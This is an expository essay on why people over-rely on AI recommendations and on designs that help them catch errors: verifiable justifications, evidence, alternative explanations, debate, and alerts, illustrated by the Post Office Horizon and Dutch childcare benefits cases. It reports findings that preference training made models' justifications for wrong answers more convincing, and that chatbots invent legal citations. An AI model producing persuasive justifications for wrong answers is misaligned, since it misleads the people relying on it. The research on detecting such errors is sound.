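The mazes also suited the theory unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped early because they saw no large effect. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed the text for relevant words, so five paragraphs may not have been much harder than one. This explanation is reasonable, but the theory can easily accommodate a failure if nobody measures the effort involved in advance.

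The account helps explain some earlier disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were easy enough to judge without help, while the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated. Few existing methods make checking an answer much easier than doing the task by hand, and Vasconcelos suggests in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that researchers may need to build some that do.

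High stakes don't guarantee that people will check, because checking may also take a lot of time or effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that someone had validated the tool. The formula also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as an AI becomes more accurate and *e* falls, so people may catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. At an error rate of 1 percent, checking an answer worth 50 cents would be worth only half a cent.

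### Why a fluent rationale persuades

A language model can write a rationale for almost any answer, and a rationale for a wrong answer can be as fluent and confident as one for a right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users mistake fluent, confident writing for reliability, especially when they have little time or energy to check. The habit may come from reading human authors, who usually need to know something about a subject to write a detailed argument about it. If a model writes equally well when it is wrong, the quality of its prose is almost no evidence that its answer is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

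Some rationales give the reader something to check. She can redo each step of a mathematical solution, for example, and may find one that doesn't follow. But a rationale for a factual answer often just adds more facts. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty and adds who signed it and where. A reader who didn't know the year probably doesn't know these details either. They make the answer look better supported, but to verify them all she now has to look up three claims instead of one.

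### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, developed a way to measure *error verifiability*, which is how well a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The measurement has four steps:

1. A reader sees a question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
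2. A reader sees the same question and answer with the justification, and judges again. This can be the same reader or a different one.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct.
4. They calculate the share of correct second judgments in each group and average the four shares.

The result is a score called *v*_bal. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

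| Model's answer | First judgment | Number of answers | Correct second judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Right | Rejects it | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Right | Accepts it | 70 | 70 (100%) |

The score is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1) / 4, or 0.725. The justifications raised the overall share of correct judgments from 80 to 89 percent. But readers rejected 10 of the 20 wrong answers both with and without them, so the whole improvement came from accepting more right answers. Giving the four groups equal weight stops the many easy cases from hiding this. A reader who accepted every answer would be correct 80 percent of the time but score only 0.5.

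A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justifications helped. If a different reader makes the second judgments, ignores the justifications, and is correct about three quarters of the answers in each group, the score will still be 0.75. It is therefore safer to compare the same readers' scores across different justifications than to interpret a single score.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as the readers. To see how closely the models resembled people, they also asked 19 undergraduates to judge solutions, half of them wrong, to competition mathematics problems. The students were correct 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the justification, a difference that could easily be chance. They could probably solve many of the problems themselves. Agreement between the students and the models was only moderate, at about 0.5 on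 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

More accurate models did not have more verifiable justifications. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. One model's accuracy on school mathematics rose by 56 percentage points, but *v*_bal hardly changed. After a stage that trained this model to produce responses people prefer, readers became worse at catching wrong answers they had first accepted, and the score for those answers fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the justifications for wrong answers more convincing.

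They also compared seven models from 2024 and 2025, and the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, where any reader would struggle. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the stronger models' justifications were more misleading. Sorting answers by the first judgment corrects only roughly for this difference in difficulty.

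Zhu and colleagues then had a model rewrite the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler wording all lowered the scores on school mathematics and had mixed effects elsewhere. This casts some doubt on the idea that making explanations easier to read is enough. Perhaps the rewriting removed details that would have exposed a mistake. Hedging the model's least confident answers didn't help much either, because its confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was right.

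Two methods did help, and both added information. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the solution with alternative solutions and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised *v*_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't work reliably for factual questions, so the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised *v*_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. Like other checks that compare answers or models, these methods miss mistakes that the answers or models share.

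### Evidence next to the answer

Another approach is to show people the documents behind an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two pieces of evidence for each claim without leaving the page, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

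| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Overall, people declined wrong verdicts 2.4 times as often as correct ones, a much better ratio than in the used-car experiment. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and declining a verdict did not commit anyone to the opposite answer. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it.

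In the two groups given explanations, 55 and 57 percent of people opened all the evidence, compared with 83 percent in the group without explanations. People seem to have used the explanations partly as a substitute for the documents. Their decisions were not clearly worse as a result, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarized the evidence. Some participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation, which they could compare with the documents.

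Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess where it came from, and some put more trust in passages that contained statistics. Those participants might also have trusted a false or misleading document if it contained enough statistics. Opening a document helps a reader check whether it supports the answer, but she also needs some reason to believe the document.

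### Citations that nobody opens

Most chatbots that cite sources give links, but Warren and colleagues report that participants in earlier studies clicked them only 10 to 28 percent of the time. In one of these studies, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, adding sources reduced over-reliance even though few people opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of credible sources may have influenced people more than the sources' contents.

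A citation is weak evidence that an answer is right if the reader hasn't opened the source. Suppose a chatbot cites a source for 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The presence of a citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favor of the answer. If the source supports 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, opening it and finding support has a likelihood ratio of 9.

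*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the AI advisers that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. These advisers sometimes *hallucinate*, producing plausible but false information. The review distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it and relying on it, and also between trying to check an answer and succeeding. Most experiments measure only reliance, so if people reject more wrong answers, researchers often can't tell whether they checked more or just became more suspicious.

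In the cost-benefit formula, suspicion raises *e*, a link to a source lowers *c*, and better evidence raises *r*. A rationale may lower *e* by making the answer seem complete, without making it easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

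General warnings do little. In one trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better in another study, perhaps because they gave people a reason to suspect some answers more than others.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A customer could have checked the chatbot's answer, but only if they suspected it was wrong and searched the rest of the site.

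Lawyers have less excuse for not checking, because they can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, and a court may punish them for citing one that doesn't. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It doesn't measure how often lawyers check, because it leaves out the fabricated citations they caught. But easy checks and high stakes were clearly not always enough to make lawyers check. In the formula, a lawyer who never suspects that a citation could be invented puts *e* near zero, so even a very quick check seems pointless.

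## Asking what else could explain it

A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations might start to doubt one if she asked how it could appear in the answer even if the case didn't exist. An *alternative explanation* would give her something specific to check.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two ways a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool can look for alternative explanations. She can judge the patient by starting from the symptoms and comparing the conditions that could have caused them, or judge the tool by starting from its diagnosis and comparing the inputs and calculations that could have led to it. She has a rebutting reason to doubt the diagnosis if another condition explains the symptoms better, and an undercutting reason if something other than disease explains why the tool gave that diagnosis.

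### A diagnosis with one condition left out

Suppose an algorithm recommends diagnosing a patient with condition A. Of 1,000 similar patients, 200 have A, 300 have B and 500 have something else. The patient's symptoms appear in 60 percent of patients with A, 60 percent of patients with B and 5 percent of the rest.

| Condition | Patients | Patients with the symptoms | Probability if nobody considers B | Probability with B included |
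|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 83% | 37% |
| B | 300 | 180 | – | 55% |
| Something else | 500 | 25 | 17% | 8% |

A doctor who never thinks of B compares 120 patients with 25 and concludes that A is very likely. The symptoms are 12 times as common with A as with "something else", but they are equally common with A and B, and more people have B.

Thinking of B corrects her calculation and suggests what evidence to look for, but it gives her no new evidence about the patient. Suppose a test is positive in 90 percent of patients with B and 10 percent of everyone else. A positive result would reduce the probability of A from 37 to 7 percent, giving her a strong rebutting reason.

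An alternative matters only if it is reasonably common and explains the facts well. If 10 of the 1,000 patients had B and 790 had something else, considering B would lower the probability of A only from 75 to 73 percent.

People are bad at noticing that an alternative is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. When the diagrams left out several major causes, people should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and so did experienced mechanics.

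### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019) ran a commercial melanoma classifier on images of the same lesions with and without ink. Without ink, it flagged 96 percent of the melanomas and 16 percent of the harmless moles. With ink, it flagged all the melanomas but also 54 percent of the harmless moles. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 6 to less than 2.

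So the ink could also explain a flag, and a doctor can test this by cropping out the ink and running the classifier again. When the researchers did this, the classifier flagged only 3 percent of the harmless moles.

A classifier could learn to flag moles marked with ink because doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them. When a dermatologist marks a mole and the classifier then flags it, the flag may therefore reflect her own suspicion. If she treats it as a second opinion, she counts the same evidence twice.

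### The Post Office and Horizon

Ignoring an alternative explanation of a computer's output contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, Horizon recorded a shortfall. Subpostmasters, who were often self-employed, ran the branches, and the Post Office usually held them responsible for shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that involved Horizon data.

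The alternative explanation was that the software had made a mistake and no money was missing. In 2015, for example, a screen froze while a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording £8,000 in cash. She pressed "enter" several more times, and Horizon recorded the cash four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times.

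A software fault is an undercutting reason, so it leaves only the base rate of theft among subpostmasters, which is presumably low, and any evidence that doesn't come from Horizon. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it noted that these cases had no independent evidence of an actual loss, only a shortage that Horizon had generated.

The subpostmasters had little chance of proving that the software was at fault. They couldn't inspect it or its error records, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Many also recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems. This false claim was especially harmful because, if true, it would have been good evidence against a software fault.

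### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when told to think of alternatives. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side normally finds the study it agrees with more convincing. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't change this. The bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

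The experiment measured whether the two sides judged the studies differently, not whether their judgments were correct. An earlier experiment, reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), came closer to measuring accuracy. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to answer general knowledge questions and say how confident they were. People's confidence was better calibrated when they wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason it might be right.

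Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked people to explain one or two imagined outcomes of an event and then estimate how likely various outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome made it seem more likely. Explaining a second outcome reduced this effect only if people found it plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) suggests why this works. To explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true, which affects how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for. Their confidence in the claim then tends to rise whether or not it is true. A rationale for an algorithm's recommendation, or for an alternative, could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

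Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who listed two. Apparently they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that few real alternatives existed.

These experiments mostly used students and did not involve algorithms. Some similar evidence comes from medicine. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists, in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly. Those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. They may have been better doctors to begin with, but the result suggests that listing alternatives helps little unless it leads to a test.

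### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Miller proposes that decision support tools stop giving recommendations, at least for important decisions that people have time to consider. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the user chooses a hypothesis and the tool shows evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion, and the tool narrows seven possible categories down to three, including basal cell carcinoma. If she selects that diagnosis, the tool shows her that the lesion's color, scarring and bleeding support it, and that its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

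One way to measure such evidence is the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Kotzen uses to measure support. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) recommend it partly because it keeps the evidence separate from the base rate. In their example, a model classifies a breast tumor as malignant. The base rate and the size of the cell nuclei count slightly against this, but the nuclei's shape counts strongly in favor. A user can see each contribution and compare any two hypotheses directly. When there are many possible diagnoses, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling them out in stages, such as first explaining why an infection is viral instead of bacterial, then comparing the viruses.

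How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives are considered. In the example with conditions A and B, the symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of A if B is left out. If B is included, the ratio is only 2.3, because many patients without A have the same symptoms. A tool that leaves out B would therefore show strong evidence for A, and its display would not reveal the omission.

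### When alternatives help and when they hurt

Three experiments compared a single explained answer with arguments or evidence for several answers.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price levels but no prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

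In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people reporting illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German law a post violated. An AI assistant either highlighted one provision and explained why it applied, or gave arguments for and against several. Each of the 300 people who had an assistant received correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

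Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims were difficult because they came from a game in which players tried to fool each other. Some participants read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which were right 78 percent of the time. Others read two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

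The table shows how often people responded correctly. For house prices, a correct response meant agreeing with the model when it was right and disagreeing when it was wrong, though someone who disagreed could still have chosen another wrong price.

| Task | One answer explained | Several answers argued |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, model right | 82% | 76% |
| House prices, model wrong | 26% | 47% |
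| Illegal posts, AI right | 87% | 82% |
| Illegal posts, AI wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Factual claims, AI right | 87% | 73% |
| Factual claims, AI wrong | 35% | 56% |

In all three experiments, seeing alternatives helped people a good deal when the AI was wrong but hurt them somewhat when it was right. The harm was clear for house prices and factual claims, but for illegal posts it could be due to chance.

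The trade is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. Assuming the rates in the table stayed the same and all mistakes were equally serious, alternatives would improve overall results only if the AI was wrong in more than 14 percent of cases for illegal posts, 24 percent for house prices and 40 percent for factual claims. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time in the first two tasks, which favored the alternatives. ChatGPT was wrong about only about 22 percent of the factual claims, so arguing both sides probably lowered overall accuracy by about six percentage points.

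An AI that was right 95 percent of the time would fall below all three thresholds, so it may make more sense to show alternatives only when a mistake is fairly likely. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) had already tested a similar design in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showing people evidence for and against a prediction when the model's confidence was low. This design depends on the model's confidence, which is often a poor guide to its mistakes.

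Part of the benefit may come from hiding the recommendation rather than showing alternatives. Le and colleagues tested this with a third group, who saw the evidence for the model's prediction but weren't told which price it supported. This group avoided the model's wrong answers about as well as the group that saw evidence for all three prices. But it disagreed with 41 percent of the model's correct answers, compared with 24 percent for the group that saw all the evidence. It seems that hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance, and that evidence for the other prices kept people from rejecting as many correct answers.

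### Tests with little or no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Some could click buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income, but they made little use of it. Miller had anticipated that people who ignore the explanation of a recommendation may also ignore evidence about alternatives.

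Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no difference in overall accuracy, but they did find a difference in how much evidence people required. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. They then calculated two numbers:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

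*H* is the share of real themes that people detect, *F* is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and *Z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling real themes from absent ones, and a lower *c* means they say "yes" on weaker evidence. Suppose one person detects 69 percent of real themes and wrongly reports 31 percent of absent ones, while another detects 84 percent and wrongly reports 50 percent. Both have a *d′* of about 1, and if half the themes are real, their accuracy is 69 and 67 percent. But the second person wrongly reports many more absent themes, and if the task were identifying a suspect, those errors would be false accusations.

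Recommendations lowered *c*, the threshold for saying that a theme was present, by 0.19 compared with working alone. When people also had a tool for exploring alternative interpretations, *c* was still 0.21 lower. People who had the tool but no recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller see the lower threshold as a hidden bias. It wasn't necessarily a mistake in this task, because people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. But the result suggests that a recommendation can influence people even when they can explore alternatives alongside it.

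### Contrastive explanations

Some systems keep the recommendation and add a *contrastive explanation*, which gives the reasons for choosing it over an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one most people would probably make. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. For a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended Pilates. The explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle but does less for flexibility.

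The 628 participants also took tests without AI before and after the main task. With scores adjusted for the first test, those who had seen these comparisons got 47 percent of the final questions right, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32 percent for those who had no AI help. So the comparisons helped people learn, which might make them better at noticing errors later.

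The comparisons did not help people notice errors during the task. With either kind of explanation, people followed 58 percent of the wrong recommendations. But this was not a fair test of whether a good alternative can expose a mistake, because when the AI's choice was wrong, the researchers' method always produced an alternative that was also wrong, and usually less appealing.

Even if the alternative is correct, this kind of explanation might not help much, because it is meant to show why the AI's choice is better. Miller objects that contrastive explanations generally give reasons for the recommendation and against everything else. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who chose first and then read why the AI disagreed followed just as many wrong recommendations. Earlier studies had found that choosing first reduces over-reliance, but the researchers suspect that criticizing people's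 own choices directly was persuasive enough to cancel this benefit.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They hoped that defending a false answer would be harder than exposing its flaws.

The evidence so far is mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single exchange of written arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories the judges had not read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues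 (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

The judges in these longer debates could not read the stories, but the debaters could quote passages, and the software confirmed that the quotations were real. Some of the benefit probably came from the verified quotations rather than the arguments, so someone who already has the documents may gain much less. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read Wikipedia passages without any AI explanation did about as well as those who read ChatGPT's arguments on both sides. The passage readers were right about 79 percent of the claims ChatGPT got right and 54 percent of those it got wrong, but reading the passages took longer than reading a single explanation.

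One of their examples shows why verified quotations matter. The claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that rank in its argument for the claim and gave the correct rank, fifth, in its argument against it. A reader who saw only the two arguments could not tell which rank was right.

An AI can also be assigned to object to another AI's recommendations. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues found some signs that such a critic helped groups rely on recommendations more appropriately. But if the critic objects to every recommendation, users can learn from it only if its objections to wrong answers are noticeably better than its objections to right ones.

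### Alternatives from the same model

ChatGPT wrote both arguments in Si and colleagues' experiment from the same ten Wikipedia passages. For 18.5 percent of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to reach a verdict. The arguments could supply the missing evidence only from ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT's own verdicts were correct for 68 percent of these claims and 80 percent of the others.

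Le and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler model. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this chose a medium price, but the correct answer was high. The participants had considered every alternative, but they relied on the model to weigh the evidence, and the model was wrong about all of them.

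*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning discuss the hypotheses. Using different sources should help more than just using different models, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

Arguments from a single model can still be useful. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment said in 27 percent of their explanations for their decisions that both arguments supported the same answer. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue each side, but it sometimes failed to make a case for the false one. For example, when it argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, it cited proposals for other missions. A reader can reject this argument without knowing anything about Neptune, because a proposed mission is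 not a visit. Newer models may be better at arguing for false claims, which would make this clue less reliable.

Sometimes the person affected by a decision is the best source of an alternative explanation. A subpostmaster who knew she had taken nothing had a strong reason, independent of Horizon, to suspect the software. She also had an obvious motive to blame the computer, so the Post Office could not take her word for it. But it could have asked Fujitsu to check her account against its records of known faults.

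## Building reasons for doubt into a decision process

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that, before anyone uses a system, designers plan checks like the one the Post Office could have requested from Fujitsu. They borrow a method called *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, in which engineers list the ways a machine could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure is, and decide what to do about it. Designers of a decision process would list the ways a recommendation could be wrong and give users information that would reveal each kind of mistake.

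### Five ways for an output to be wrong

| Cause of the error | Example of a signal |
|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | A separate system detects barking in a video that the model labeled "cat" |
| Changed conditions | A warning that the case is unlike the training data |
| Missing features | A job seeker reports coding skills that the model doesn't ask about |
| Bias | A counterfactual in which changing only the applicant's gender reverses the decision |
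| Spurious correlation | Research showing that faces don't reveal criminality |

Missing features are common because designers have to choose a short list of inputs. Some American systems estimated employability using only occupation, education, work history and county. They would underestimate someone who had taught herself to program and overestimate someone who could work only a few hours because he was caring for a relative. Officials are unlikely to notice such gaps, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest letting the job seeker fill them.

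Among the reasons for doubt, spurious correlations are the hardest to design for. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no tool that detects them, and advise designers to read the scientific literature before building anything. If the literature shows that a model can't work, it is more sensible to abandon the model than to attach a warning to it.

People may not use a signal even when they have it. The Vincennes crew had a flight schedule and an altitude reading on board, but neither prevented the mistake.

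### Whether a biased output is more likely to be false

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that the main objection to bias is moral, but they also treat bias as a reason to think an output is false. This is because gender or nationality rarely causes what a system predicts, and because they think biased systems are generally less accurate.

This is doubtful as a general rule, because a model can predict well from correlations that aren't causal. Suppose 18 percent of noncitizens' benefit claims contain errors, compared with 12 percent of citizens' claims, because the forms are hard to follow in a second language. A model that uses nationality can then predict errors better than one that doesn't. If the agency reviews every claim with an estimated risk above 15 percent, it would review a noncitizen's claim but not the same claim from a citizen, yet the model's estimate of the noncitizen's risk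 may be right. Selecting her claim because of her nationality is still discrimination, which is enough reason for the agency to stop.

Bias is better evidence of error when the training data reflect unequal treatment. If staff examined noncitizens' claims more strictly than citizens' in the past, they will have found a larger share of the errors in noncitizens' claims. The model will then overestimate noncitizens' risk, and an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this because it uses the same records. To detect the overestimate, the agency would need to check a random sample of claims, all equally strictly.

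### The Dutch childcare benefits system

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013 its benefits office, then part of the tax authority, introduced a model to select claims for review. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model's role in the scandal.

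The finance ministry explained the system in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, the model gave claims for childcare and rent benefits a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an error. The average score was 0.05. Staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores without knowing the scores or why the claims had been selected. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, managers had chosen to tell them as little as possible.

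Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also say that staff had no other information at this first stage. The ministry describes a fuller review, in which staff compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. By the ministry's account, staff could check the claim but not the grounds for suspecting it. Parents were worse off, because those who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International. Meanwhile, the office held back new benefits, sometimes for months, and any increase in existing ones.

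Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest several signals that might have helped. Some of their suggestions are conjecture because the office had not published all of the model's inputs. The ministry's letter, which came three months after they submitted their paper, contradicts a few of their assumptions.

| Suggested signal | How well it fits the system |
|---|---|
| Several years of paid taxes and registration at the stated address | Plausible, since one known group of criminals had used false addresses |
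| A warning that a claim is unusual | Conjecture, since the authors could not confirm that there were unusual claims |
| A short distance between home and childcare | Probably not new evidence, since the model already treated long distances as riskier |
| A notice that fraudsters have changed their methods | Possible, but the office did update the model with new cases |
| A counterfactual that changes the claimant's nationality | Could have exposed the use of nationality against noncitizens, but not against dual nationals |

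The distance example shows how easily a plausible signal can mislead. The model already lowered the score for short distances, so a reviewer who took a short distance as further evidence of honesty would have counted it twice. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp had guessed that the model raised the score for short distances and that fraudsters had responded by naming childcare providers farther away. If they had been right, a short distance would have been evidence of honesty that the model counted as evidence of fraud.

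They also write that the system wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality, but according to the Ministerie van Financiën, the model's only nationality input was whether a claimant was Dutch, and it scored dual nationals who were Dutch exactly like other Dutch citizens. The office included this input partly because staff found more errors in noncitizens' claims. It became less predictive over time, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The data protection authority judged its use until then unlawful and discriminatory, even though it had some predictive value.

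Removing nationality as an input would not have removed all the bias. The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), notes that the "age" of a claimant's citizen service number, another input, also had a discriminatory effect. Recent immigrants presumably have newer numbers. A counterfactual that changed only nationality would not have revealed this effect.

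The study reports that staff reduced or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the claims the model selected. That doesn't show the model was accurate, because a reduced benefit doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. In a sample of 100 childcare claims that staff had stopped, the office had asked 92 parents for information. It received no complete reply from 88 of them, and sent only six of those a reminder. The ministry admits that the office wrongly cut benefits when documents didn't arrive or staff failed to record them properly. The office then used the results of these reviews to retrain the model, so it may have taught the model to predict who would fail to answer a letter.

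The study found no sign that staff treated claims selected by the model more harshly than claims selected in other ways, though it did not assess whether their decisions were right. This suggests that more information about the model would not have been enough. Under the rules at the time, a family could lose all of its childcare benefits over a missing signature, whatever had prompted the review.

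### When to raise an alert

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that how strong a reason for doubt must be before the system shows it should depend on the stakes, but they don't specify further. It should also depend on how much time staff have to investigate alerts. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, and staff need 20 minutes to investigate each alert.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
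|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that trigger an alert | 400 | 800 |
| Right recommendations that trigger an alert | 180 | 1,800 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 31% |
| Staff time needed | 193 hours | 867 hours |

The loose setting exposes 400 more mistakes but takes about 100 extra minutes for each one. That time is worthwhile if a mistake would leave a family without its benefits, but not if it would delay a small refund by a day.

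With 200 hours available, staff could spend 20 minutes on each alert under the strict setting but less than five under the loose one. If they recognized fewer than half of the mistakes in that shorter time, they would correct fewer mistakes than under the strict setting.

Adding signals has a similar drawback. If five independent signals each go off for 5 percent of correct recommendations, at least one will go off for 23 percent of them. Designers should therefore list every failure they can think of but not necessarily create an alert for each one. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest showing signals only when the model labels someone as suspicious. This protects honest claimants without overloading staff, but staff will get no warning about fraudulent claims that the model has passed.

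They also suggest recording which features were important in past mistakes and warning staff when the same combination comes up again. An advantage is that the agency can measure how often the warning is right.

The Dutch benefits office based its review threshold on staffing, so when it had few reviewers, it reviewed only the claims with the highest scores. This kept delays short, but a family's chance of having its payment held up depended partly on how many reviewers were available that month.

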